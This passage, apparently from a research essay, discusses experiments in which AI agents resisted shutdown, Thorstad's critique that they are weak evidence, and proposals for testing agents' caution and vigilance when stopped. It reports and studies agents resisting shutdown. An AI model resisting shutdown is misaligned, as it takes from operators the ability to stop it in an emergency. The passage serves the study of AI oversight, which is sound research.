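Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence that future AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The experiment used one low-stakes task, and most of the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions came from one model. He is right that much of the behaviour looks like confusion about conflicting instructions. But confusion can also be dangerous, because an operator who needs to stop an agent in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

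### Testing vigilance and caution

All these experiments measure obedience. To test caution, researchers would have to let an agent work, stop it partway and examine what it left behind. This would be fairly easy for programming tasks, where they could check whether the software still ran or whether the agent had left a database half converted. Biyani and colleagues gave agents recorded histories in their benchmark trials and did not carry out any of the agents' commands, so the shutdowns had no such effects to examine.

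To test vigilance, researchers could have the agent present overseers with a mix of sound and harmful plans, and count how many harmful ones the overseers failed to stop. Somebody would first have to decide which plans were worse than shutdown. That is easy if a plan deletes a company's backups, but much harder if the agent is advising a government on pensions, where people disagree about which outcome is better and may not see the results for decades.
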